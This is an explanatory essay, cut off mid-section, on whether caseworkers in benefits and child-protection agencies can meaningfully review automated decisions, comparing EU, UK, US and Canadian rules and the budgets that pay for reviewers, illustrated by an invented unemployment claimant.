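# Whether frontline public agencies can meaningfully review automated decisions, and what funding that requires

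## Automated decisions in frontline agencies and who pays to check them

A frontline agency is a public body whose staff decide individual cases, such as a benefits office, unemployment agency or child-protection hotline. Scholars call these agencies street-level bureaucracies. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the book most closely associated with the term, Lipsky argued that their staff face huge caseloads, unclear goals and too little money, but have considerable discretion over what each member of the public gets. Their job titles vary by place (eligibility worker, adjudicator, decision maker), but "caseworker" covers them all.

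Agencies have been handing parts of their decision-making to software for more than two decades. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) traces the shift in the United States to poorly resourced federal and state agencies that wanted, among other things, to contain costs. An automated decision is one that software either makes itself or recommends to a caseworker, who then approves it. Governments that use such software usually promise that a member of staff will check the result. How effective that check is depends on when the reviewer becomes involved, what information she can see at that point, and whether her time is funded.

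### One claim, from application to appeal

Dana, an invented claimant, packed boxes in a warehouse for two years and left to look after her sick father. She applies for unemployment benefit. According to *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a caseworker in the American system mainly has to settle whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether she left the job through no fault of her own. Leaving to care for a sick relative can meet the second requirement.

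Dana fills in an online form and uploads her payslips and a letter from her father's doctor. The agency asks the warehouse for its account of why she left. A person or an automated system then adds up her earnings, weighs the two accounts and writes a determination, which a caseworker signs. The agency starts paying her or sends a notice of denial, which she can appeal to a hearing officer.

Her rent falls due whether or not the agency has decided. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, US agencies paid unemployment benefit on time in 97 per cent of cases, according to Martin and colleagues, but the figure fell below 60 per cent when claims surged. Delays like that are a large part of the case for automation. A slow check also harms the people it protects, because they wait longer for a decision.

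### Where software enters

The oldest kind of automation applies fixed rules. Programmers write the rules and procedures that caseworkers follow into code. A 2025 report on AI in state and local government by the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, calls this an "expert system". For Dana, such a program adds up her wages over a set period and compares the total with a legal minimum. The same inputs always give the same answer, so the program is easy to test, but a mistake in the code affects every claimant in the same position. If the programmer left out one quarter's wages, everyone who needs that quarter to qualify is wrongly denied. Calo and Citron report that programmers wrote wrong rules into American benefit systems, more often through mistake or inattention than by design. Colorado's system ran on more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public comment procedure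 for regulations.

A statistical model, by contrast, is fitted to past cases and scores each new case by how closely it resembles those that turned out to involve error, fraud or risk. The agency sets a threshold, and the model flags any case that scores above it for someone to examine. It might flag Dana's claim because claims with disputed reasons for leaving have often gone wrong before. The model can flag sound claims and miss bad ones. Lowering the threshold catches more bad claims but also sends more sound ones to caseworkers, who need hours to clear them. A model can also become less accurate as conditions change, so Martin and colleagues want agencies to keep monitoring it after launch.

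The newest of these tools are language models, which generate text from patterns in very large collections of existing text. An agency can use one to summarize Dana's file in a paragraph or to draft the determination. These models typically err by omitting or inventing something in otherwise fluent prose, and the same error may not recur in the next file. The summary might leave out the doctor's letter, and the draft would then state that she simply quit. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) lists AI uses that officials had identified in four large departments, covering benefits, tax, home affairs and justice. Thirteen were for drafting and seven for summarizing cases, compared with seven for fraud detection and seven for sorting cases.

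Martin and colleagues rank the possible uses of AI in a benefits office by how much they are likely to influence the outcome. Routine process automation and the reading of scanned forms are at the low end, with summaries nearby. Fraud flags are near the high end, and full automation of the decision is at the top. Summaries belong near the low end only if the caseworker still opens the documents. If she has six minutes and reads only the summary, leaving out a doctor's letter decides the case as surely as a recommendation to deny the claim would.

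Agencies may not know how much their staff use AI, which would make it hard to design checks on the drafts it produces. The Roosevelt Institute compares a 2023 survey of mayors, in which 2 per cent of cities reported using AI, with a 2024 survey of senior government workers, more than half of whom said they used it regularly. The comparison is loose because the surveys covered different groups in different years, but it fits the institute's suggestion that individual staff have started using these tools before any official decision.

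### Where a person can check

A person can review Dana's claim before the decision takes effect, after the claim is flagged, on appeal, or in a sample audit. A hypothetical agency shows how much these checks differ. Suppose it decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 600 wrong: 350 people receive money they should not, and 250 receive too little or nothing. Its fraud model flags 500 claims, including 150 of the 350 overpayments. Suppose also that reviewers make no mistakes and that nobody appeals an overpayment.

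| Point of review | Claims a person examines | Errors within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | 10,000 | 600 |
| After a flag | 500 | 150 |
| On appeal | Only those that claimants bring | At most 250 |
| Random sample audit | 400 | About 24 |

Only review before a decision takes effect can cover every claim and prevent harm to the claimant altogether. It is also the most expensive check, and reviewers make mistakes. A caseworker who sees a finished earnings total has no reason to suspect a missing quarter unless she recalculates it from the payslips. Even with contrary evidence in front of her, she may accept the automated decision, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

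Checking flags costs far less because the reviewer reads only 500 claims. She can stop 150 overpayments and clear the other 350 flagged claims, which matters a great deal to the people who made them. But she never sees the remaining 450 errors, which are among the 9,500 claims the model didn't flag. They include all 250 underpayments and wrongful denials, because the model wasn't built to look for those. The agency won't learn of these errors from its own records, which show only how many flags were sound. An official who relies on those records could think the system is accurate while it goes on denying people like Dana.

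Claimants can appeal to a hearing officer, who can take new evidence and, unlike many caseworkers in practice, has the authority to reverse the decision. But the claimant must know that something went wrong and have the time and nerve to fight it while living without the money. Calo and Citron describe American systems that cut benefits without explanation and kept no audit trail showing why. They add that judicial review had limited value because people tend to defer to a computer's findings. A successful appeal also corrects only one case. If a faulty rule caused the error, the other people it affected will not get a correction until somebody fixes the code and reopens their files.

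In a sample audit, the agency draws claims at random and an expert works each one out again from the law and the original documents. Martin and colleagues call this a "human alongside the loop". In the invented agency, a sample of 400 claims would turn up about 24 errors, so the audit directly corrects very little. Its main use is to estimate the error rate across all claims, flagged and unflagged, paid and refused, which here would be 6 per cent, give or take a little over two percentage points. None of the other checks can provide that estimate unless the agency reviews every claim. The audit can still miss rare faults. If a coding mistake affects only ten of the 10,000 claims, a sample of 400 has about a one in three chance of including any of them.

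There is disagreement about which uses need which checks. Martin and colleagues object to rules that require the same safeguards for every use of AI in benefits, and they want scrutiny to increase with the software's autonomy. In their view, a right to opt out of trivial automation, such as a test for blank forms, would force agencies to run two systems side by side and slow everyone's claims. They also point out that people deciding without software often make mistakes. By their account, nearly half of the denials in US food assistance in 2022 were either wrong or lacked proper notice. This is a good argument against reviewing everything by default, and an equally good one for sample audits, which measure the mistakes of caseworkers and software on the same scale.

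### Who controls what

Dana's caseworker is at the bottom of an accountability chain, in which each body answers to the one above it. The chain runs down from the legislature and the finance ministry to the department, the agency, the software vendor and finally the caseworker.

The legislature makes the law on entitlement and grants the money. In the United Kingdom, Parliament votes limits for different categories of a department's spending, and the Treasury, the finance ministry, enforces them. Under its *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025), the Treasury has the final say on which budget an item of spending belongs to. Parliament also grants some money in advance each year, as in HM Treasury's *Vote on Account for 2026-27*, so that existing services can continue until it has considered the full plans.

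Departments write the detailed rules and divide the money. Under the same guidance, a department proposing a new policy must estimate its effect on public spending before the decision and settle the financing at the same time. If the policy places a new burden on local councils, even through guidance, the department must fund that burden in full. A ministerial promise that council staff will check automated decisions appears to fall under this rule.

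An agency decides how many caseworkers to hire within its budget, how many claims each must clear in a day, and which claims go to a person. But many agencies cannot fill the posts they have. The Roosevelt Institute reports that in November 2023, American state and local governments had twice as many openings as hires, and that eligibility workers were among the roles with the highest vacancy rates. Idaho's head of human resources spoke of looking for ways to use technology to enrol people in benefits with fewer staff. A shortage of caseworkers therefore gives agencies a reason to buy software, but also makes it harder for them to check the software's decisions.

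The vendor controls the code, and often what appears on the caseworker's screen. An agency can use the contract to demand explanations and records, but it needs staff who can judge them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed leaders across 120 British public bodies and found that only 28 per cent thought their organisation had the internal capability to monitor and manage its suppliers' performance. Calo and Citron describe litigation over home care in Arkansas in which officials admitted that they did not know how their own system worked, and its makers could not or would not explain it.

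That leaves the caseworker, who signs the decision. Hers may be the only name Dana sees, yet she chose neither the software nor the number of claims on her desk. In American food assistance, the federal government funds the benefit, while state employees assess the applicants.

### Project money and running costs

Frontline agencies receive project money, which is a one-off sum to build or buy something, and money for running costs, which recur every year and include wages, rent, subscriptions and repairs. An agency can often buy software with project money, but it pays caseworkers from the money for running costs, and decisions need checking for as long as claims keep arriving. The Roosevelt Institute puts the average pay and benefits of American public administrators at about $63 an hour. At that rate, spending fifteen minutes on each of 10,000 claims a year would take 2,500 hours and cost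 roughly $157,500 every year.

British budget rules separate money for software from money for staff unusually clearly. Investment in new assets counts as capital, and pay counts as resource, the Treasury's word for current spending. Under the 2025–26 guidance, a department may generally move money from its resource budget to its capital budget, outside certain protected portions, so it can spend money meant for caseworkers on software. Moving money the other way requires a waiver, which the Treasury handles like a request for emergency funds. HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) has since replaced that edition, and *PESA 2026* (2026), the annual statistics on public spending, still shows separate resource and capital budgets for each department.

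Most welfare payments come from a budget that can rise and fall with demand, but a department's staff are normally paid from a separate budget with a fixed limit. Departments may not transfer money from the first to the second, so if a team of reviewers prevents £1 million of overpayments, the department cannot use that saving to pay their wages.

A department can still hire reviewers and bid for more resource money, which covers current spending, but many of the British leaders told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that capital is easier to get. In the 2020 and 2021 spending reviews, resource money made up less than half of new digital and data funding, against an industry benchmark of 78 per cent. DSIT also found that organisations can fund outside contractors from capital budgets more easily than they can get money for permanent posts, although the average digital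 contractor costs £182,000 a year and the average permanent employee £61,000. Those figures are for technical staff, but it seems reasonable to expect the same pressure on caseworkers, whose pay also counts as current spending.

The split is less clear than it used to be, because agencies increasingly rent software by subscription, which is a running cost. The vendor's annual fee then competes with caseworkers' wages for the same money. HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) found that business cases do not always include the money to run a service, and that departments often treat that money as something to cut during the year. The review proposed trials that combine the budgets for changing and running live digital services. It also cited Estonia, which, when it approves an investment, estimates future maintenance at 20 per cent of the capital cost over a system's five-year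 life. Maintenance funding keeps the software working, but it pays for somebody to reread Dana's file only if the department counts that person's time as part of running the service.

The *State Software Budgeting Handbook* (Carnahan, Hart and Jaquith) reports that the US federal government matches billions of dollars of state and local spending each year on computer systems for programmes such as Medicaid and unemployment insurance. The rate at which it matches an expense affects whether a state finds it cheaper to buy a system or to employ people to check one.

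This leaves the questions of whether the promised human checks can work and how much they would cost. Legal definitions vary, but a review is meaningful in the ordinary sense only if the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to change an outcome, and does change it when it is wrong. The money for this must come every year from a budget that can lawfully cover wages.

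## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Laws that provide for human review of automated decisions differ in how much the reviewer has to do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend such review. Twenty-three are enacted or proposed laws, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. Green found them by searching for recent legislation and following up academic and press coverage, so his counts don't describe the world's laws as a whole.

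The largest group, 20 documents, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, one click by a caseworker is enough to exempt Dana's claim from such a rule. Green points out that this gives agencies a reason to add a token reviewer. Such a rule also doesn't cover many disputed systems, because in courts and child protection a person usually makes the final decision already.

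Another 14 documents rely on an official's discretion to reject what the software recommends. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores calls to its child-protection hotline by how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. When critics objected that the score would dictate outcomes, the county replied that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2016, when it let judges consult a risk score in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that is allowed only to confirm what the judge would have decided anyway.

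The remaining seven documents require human input to be "meaningful". A Washington State law, for instance, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green draws three components from them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the software, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the software's recommendation. The components do not include time or money. Green doubts that people can reliably review decisions this way, and proposes that agencies publicly justify each system before using it.

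### The European Union's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of unemployment benefit. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that the law authorises. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), only the first two exceptions explicitly guarantee a chance to contest the decision with a human being. A benefits office would normally use the third, which requires the authorising law to provide "suitable measures" to protect the person.

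Official guidance supplies some of the detail that the article leaves out. European data protection regulators require oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, quotes their guidance that when someone requests a review of an automated decision, the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and should assess the case thoroughly.

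The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant, who brought a case over a score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. By the same logic, an agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow a fraud score could not escape Article 22 by showing that they had signed the decisions. But applying the ruling to benefits is an inference, because the case was about contracts, and the court did not say how much reliance counts as strong.

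Regulators do enforce the article. Mills & Reeve report that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud. Uber has appealed. The software acted with no human assessment, so the case is much easier to decide than one in which a hurried employee approved every suspension.

### The British test

The United Kingdom has moved the word "meaningful" from guidance into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The wording has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but anyone judging it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is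 the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The section does not clearly stop a minister from declaring that a very brief check is enough.

The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. Under this wording, a decision would not count as entirely automated even if the official who had that opportunity never used it.

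*Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI and Shoosmiths' report on human review under British law, distinguishes two roles for review. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and an organisation may also have a duty to provide it after software has decided. If Dana were claiming in Britain and her caseworker were meaningfully involved, the special rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply to her claim. If the caseworker were not, the agency could often still automate the decision, but it would have to tell Dana about it, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she requested it. If a token check passed for a real one, she would get no proper review before the decision and would lose the right to demand one afterwards under these provisions, though she could still use the ordinary benefit appeal.

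The Act bars solely automated significant decisions that rest on health information or other sensitive data unless the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises the decision, with further conditions on public interest. The doctor's letter in Dana's file could bring her claim under this restriction, so the decision's lawfulness might depend on whether the caseworker really took part. A briefing published by UK Parliament warned that the bill would allow computers to take significant decisions with nobody involved. The briefing also noted that the Department for Work and Pensions, the British benefits ministry, cites human involvement as a key safeguard in its automated detection of benefit fraud.

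The regulator, the ICO, gives the most detailed account of the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. Under the guidance, a reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the result, and should be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She also needs training in the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects all this in every case, before the decision takes effect, and advises organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

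Spot checks do not count as meaningful human review, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. This is reasonable from Dana's point of view, since auditing someone else's file doesn't help her. But to meet the test, an agency could assign all its reviewers to individual decisions and have nobody left to audit a sample and estimate its overall error rate.

The draft also leaves a gap around software that applies simple rules. The ICO considers that software may not be making a decision of its own if it only applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's payment system that rejects certain types of card. A program that compares Dana's wages with a legal minimum looks rather similar, although the ICO gives refusing a benefit as an example of a decision with legal effect. If the rules on automated decisions don't cover such programs, they don't cover mistakes in the programs'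 code either.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets similar conditions, and some practical ones, for reviews that a claimant requests after an automated decision. The reviewer should see all the relevant data and the original facts, and must consider any new evidence from the claimant. The agency has one month to act on the request, or up to three if it is complex.

These conditions may still change because the ICO published them as a draft in March 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version stays available until the regulator finalises the new one. A statutory code of practice will follow. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but that it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents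 And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming in November 2026.

### Rules for AI systems and public agencies

The EU's AI Act regulates the system and the organisation that uses it, whereas Article 22 starts from the rights of the person affected. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that, in employment at least, a system may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, so requiring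 a person to sign off does not remove the oversight duty.

These duties do not bind benefits offices yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement in decisions with greater impact. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, federal agencies cannot make decisions with a high or very high impact without "specific human intervention points", and a human must make the final decision. The quoted clause does not specify what that person must read before deciding. The directive also requires staff training.

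New York's LOADinG Act, as the state legislature passed it in 2024, defined meaningful human review as oversight by people who are trained in the automated system, understand its risks and limits, and can approve, deny or modify its decisions. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the act, so the definition is better evidence of what legislators intended than of what agencies must do now.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies to US federal agencies. Agencies that use AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety must train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not govern a state unemployment office like Dana's, which is subject to older rules about who may decide.

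### Decisions reserved for civil servants

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces those older rules to the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935 created the federal-state system of unemployment insurance but left hiring to the states. Reports of late payments and political appointments soon followed, and in 1939 Congress required the states to choose staff on merit. Merit staff are civil servants hired for their ability and protected from political pressure.

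The US Department of Labor reserves for merit staff any task that is "inherently governmental", meaning too closely tied to the public interest to hand to a contractor. In January 2021 it listed four such tasks in unemployment insurance: advising claimants on their eligibility, analysing facts to make a determination, making the determination, and directly supervising the people who do these things. The department added that automated systems may not determine fraud or overpayment. States have more freedom over who does routine data entry and programming.

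Ho and colleagues conclude that this list appears to rule out most automation, including some that only assists a caseworker. A chatbot that advised Dana on her eligibility would be doing work reserved for civil servants, as would a tool that weighed her account against the warehouse's, even if a civil servant signed the result.

Yet the department's handbook, last revised in 2012, acknowledges that some states let software decide limited issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work. It allows this when the facts "lead to only one conclusion", and requires a caseworker to step in when they do not. Ho and colleagues think this rule would be very hard to enforce. A caseworker would have to consider Dana's reason for leaving, because her account and her employer's may conflict. But if the software overlooks the doctor's letter, the remaining facts may seem to lead to only one conclusion,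 and no caseworker will see the claim.

In food assistance, federal regulations allow only merit staff to interview applicants and certify them for benefits. A study for the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge, interpreted this to mean that a merit worker "must make the final decision on every case", although the regulation does not use the words "final decision". Under that interpretation, software can organise the file and "stage the case" for a caseworker but cannot approve or deny it. The agency's 2025 guidance on advanced automation covers merit staffing only briefly. It relies on a different rule, which requires states to report major changes, including a substantial increase in their reliance on automation. A state can therefore automate a great deal and still comply with that rule if it reports the change.

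The uncertainty mattered most when claims surged. During the pandemic, state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal volume of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 per cent. Ho and colleagues, who favour regular evaluation of these systems, argue that states had to choose between federal standards for prompt, accurate decisions and unclear staffing rules. Many chose the federal standards and experimented with AI.

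Unlike most of the newer laws, merit staffing requires a particular kind of employee to decide a claimant's case, but it doesn't settle how many of these employees there should be. In 2010, some states had rising caseloads but only temporary money, which made it hard to hire permanent merit staff. The Food and Nutrition Service suggested that these states use temporary workers for data entry and scanning, so that existing merit staff would have more time for applicants.

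### Who has to pay for the reviewer

The table compares these texts with the conditions for a meaningful review. "Time" means a minimum amount of working time per case, not a deadline for the agency.

| Text | Authority | Information | Competence | Time | Money or staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with EU guidance | Can change the decision | All relevant data | Required | None | None |
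| UK 2025 Act, with draft ICO guidance | Can alter the decision | Relevant data and factors | Training in the system | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard or reverse the output | Must be able to interpret the output | Competence and training | None | "Support", undefined |
| Canada's directive (2021 wording) | Human makes the final decision at high impact | Not specified in the quoted clause | Staff training | None | None |
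| New York's LOADinG Act (2024 text) | Can approve, deny or modify | Understanding of the system's risks and limits | Training in the system | None | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Suitable oversight | Ability to interpret the output | Operator training | None; review must be "timely" | None |
| US merit-staffing rules | Civil servant decides | Analysis of the facts | Hiring on ability | None | Type of employee, but no number |

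None of these texts obliges a government to fund the reviewer. The AI Act comes closest because it mentions support, which could reasonably include enough time to do the job. But Article 26 also leaves the organisation free to arrange its own resources for oversight, and an agency could cite that in its defence. A British council might invoke the Treasury's rule that departments must fund the new burdens they impose. That rule governs budgets between public bodies and gives a claimant no right to a properly staffed review.

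Official cost estimates can also leave out reviewers' pay. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, puts the cost of reading the new guidance at £111 per organisation. Its summary of costs for public bodies also includes updated processes and paperwork, and possible challenges from the public, but not reviewers' pay. This is partly because the assessment covers only the effects of the guidance, not those of the Act behind it. Still, an agency that budgeted from the summary would set aside money for reading the guidance but none for the staff needed to provide meaningful involvement.

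### Full authority and two minutes

Suppose the caseworker who receives Dana's claim has full legal power to reject the software's output but only two minutes to read the file. The software recommends denying the claim because Dana quit her job. The caseworker reads the recommendation, glances at the warehouse's account and signs the denial without opening the doctor's letter.

Under a literal reading of "solely", this decision is not solely automated, because a person took part. It also satisfies Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision, and would pass the British test for the intelligence services. Whether it satisfies the merit-staffing rules is less clear. A civil servant made the determination, as the rules require, but the Department of Labor also reserves the analysis of the facts for civil servants, and here the software did nearly all of that analysis.

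The European guidance and the ICO's draft give Dana her best argument, because the caseworker did not consider the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier advice based on the same principle, that reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. The AI Act is harder to apply because its duties concern how the developer built the system and how the agency equipped the caseworker. Dana's lawyer would have to argue that two minutes fell short of the necessary support.

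She would also have to prove what happened, because the signature looks the same whether or not the caseworker opened the letter. A log of the documents the caseworker opened would help, but a ticked box marked "reviewed" would not. Caseworkers' rate of agreement with the software is weaker evidence than it seems, because a careful reviewer of accurate software would also agree with it nearly all the time. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that decisions are really automated.

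A legal minimum review time, such as fifteen minutes, would be a crude remedy. Two minutes may be plenty for checking one wage total against one payslip, but far too little for a disputed resignation. Caseworkers need permission to spend as long on a difficult claim as the evidence requires, and a workload that lets them do so. None of the texts in the table clearly guarantees either.

The agency has a financial reason to keep reviews short. At the Roosevelt Institute's figure of $63 an hour, checking 10,000 claims a year costs about $21,000 at two minutes each and $157,500 at fifteen. If the ICO found that a British agency's two-minute checks were not meaningful, the agency would have to offer claimants human intervention on request, which takes staff time from the same budget. These duties fall on the agency, as the body responsible for the data, and not on the Treasury, which limits what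 the agency's parent department can spend on staff.

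## Theories of how scarce resources shape frontline judgement

A caseworker who has two minutes for a claim must leave some of it unread. In 1980, Lipsky tried to explain how people in this position choose what to leave out, and why their choices can matter more than the written rules. He was writing about American schools, police forces, courts and welfare offices before software made many of their decisions.

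### How routines become policy

Lipsky assumes that frontline staff have more work than they have the means to do. He cites an observer who reported that one criminal court dealt with 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. The shortage also limits what caseworkers know, because reliable information about a person takes time to collect. Other officials can sometimes work out whether another hour of searching would be worth it, but Lipsky thinks frontline staff rarely have time even for that calculation. On this account, Dana's caseworker leaves the doctor's letter unopened because the next claim is waiting, not because she has weighed the letter's value.

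Caseworkers cope by rationing their attention. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) described how they simplify, by sorting people into categories that make a case quicker to grasp, and develop routines for getting through tasks. His example is the lower courts, where judges set bail and passed sentence without knowing the defendant's background because everyone involved wanted to clear the list. An automated recommendation makes simplifying very easy, because it reduces Dana's file to one word, "deny", before the caseworker has opened it.

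Lipsky's final step is to argue that frontline workers' routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If most caseworkers in an agency read only the software's summary, then on this view the agency's policy is to decide claims from summaries, whatever the law says about meaningful involvement. This is partly true by definition, since Lipsky counts what people actually receive as the policy. His claim that scarcity produces the routines could be false.

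He supports the claim with observations from many agencies rather than a test, and he accepts that it has exceptions. Besides workload, he blames conflicting goals and the stress of dealing with people who have no choice but to use the service. A small cut in caseload may therefore change nothing. A teacher with 27 pupils instead of 30 still has to manage a full classroom, even though the school system has paid for 10 per cent more teachers.

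### Why extra staff may bring extra cases

Lipsky argues that demand for public services grows to meet the supply, so hiring more people may not relieve the pressure on staff. He compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where lanes added to relieve congestion attracted more drivers until the journey took as long as before. When Boston opened neighbourhood offices called Little City Halls, complaints requesting city services rose by a third. New York publicised its 911 emergency number so successfully that it later had to ask people to use it less.

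New staff can also end up working on neglected cases instead of giving each case more time. Lipsky describes caseworkers who informally divide their cases into active ones and ones they never get to. Suppose ten caseworkers have 100 cases each and work on 40. If the agency hires two more, each caseworker has about 83 cases but still works on 40. The agency now works on 480 cases instead of 400, but spends no more time on each.

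Extra staff can attract extra demand, but less so for unemployment benefit, where demand depends partly on job losses that staffing doesn't affect. Even there, an easier form or a better-known right to human review would bring in people who would otherwise not have applied or complained. Managers also control some of the demand. If an agency doubles the team that checks fraud flags, it can lower the software's threshold and send the team twice as many, in which case each person flagged would get no more careful a hearing than before.

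Lipsky concludes that "for any imaginable increase" in resources, agencies will tend to reproduce the same quality of service at a higher volume. His examples don't justify so strong a conclusion, because they show that demand can absorb new capacity but not how much it usually absorbs. He recognises that serving more people has value, since the wider road does get more commuters to New York, and he denies that his analysis is a "counsel of despair". According to the publisher's description of the thirtieth-anniversary edition, he shows that managers regularly bring such agencies into line with public purposes, which is a more hopeful view still.

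An agency could break the cycle by capping the number of cases each reviewer receives. Lipsky expected governments to allow this mainly in small, carefully managed pilots, because the cost per case looks unacceptably high compared with ordinary practice. If he is right, funding more reviewers will make reviews more careful only if the agency also keeps the cap when claims rise.

### From caseworkers to system designers

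Lipsky assumed that caseworkers had discretion to ration. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that computers had taken away much of that discretion in large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases. Their main example is the Dutch system of student grants.

Dutch student grant officers once had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. After computers arrived in the mid-1960s, the ministry had to standardise one step after another so that the machines could process them. By the early 1980s officers were still formally responsible for decisions, but they could do little except accept or reject the computer's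 proposal.

A 1986 law set out in detail how to assess students' applications, and a new agency let a computer decide them. Staff typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. When students began entering their own data, the agency started to become a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff maintain the software and answer questions but decide no routine cases.

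Discretion moved to the people who designed the system. Designers have to turn vague legal terms into exact conditions, and their choices apply to everyone. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis therefore want parliament to examine how agencies translate law into code, and agencies to publish their decision trees. They also propose hardship clauses for people whose circumstances the code doesn't cover.

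Bovens and Zouridis see benefits in automation. They welcome the end of decisions based on a student's car, and cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. But most of the errors in that research arose where the software gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a note that the screen-level arrangement, which mixes software and staff, may be only the "third-best option", behind both of the others. This is a problem for laws that promise human review, because adding a caseworker to an automated process also mixes the two.

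Later writers doubt that frontline discretion disappears so completely. *Automated discretion*, a chapter in a volume edited by Evans and Hupe, argues that governments change caseworkers' discretion when they hand tasks to information technology. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* disputes a similar claim, that managers had ended frontline discretion through procedures, budgets and surveillance. Chang and Brewer (2022) write that frontline staff still have substantial discretion, although senior officials may have more formal authority.

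Bovens and Zouridis thought automation would spread most easily where the law has an "if this, then that" structure, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Dana's claim involves both fixed rules and judgement. A computer can add up her wages, but someone must still decide whether caring for her father counts as a good reason to leave. Even if software makes that decision, a caseworker may choose which box on the form describes Dana's reason, or whether to telephone the doctor. The caseworker then uses discretion when preparing the data, and a reviewer who checks only the software's output will miss mistakes made at that stage.

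### A limited number of overrides

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models scarcity mathematically. A caseworker follows a standing rule but may override it up to K times over T periods, so each override she uses leaves fewer for later cases. She might face this limit because housing places are scarce, managers question frequent exceptions, or she has little time.

The model is set in homelessness services. In each period, two households arrive and there is one place, which the rule gives to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the rule has picked the household that would benefit more. The model assumes that the caseworker can see this gain and wants the largest total benefit.

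She should use an override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it. Let V(n, k) be the best total benefit she can expect with n periods left and k overrides in hand. In the current period, with n periods left including this one, her threshold is:

**threshold = V(n − 1, k) − V(n − 1, k − 1)**

The first term is what she can expect from the remaining periods if she keeps the override, and the second is what she can expect if she uses it. The difference is the value of having one more override later.

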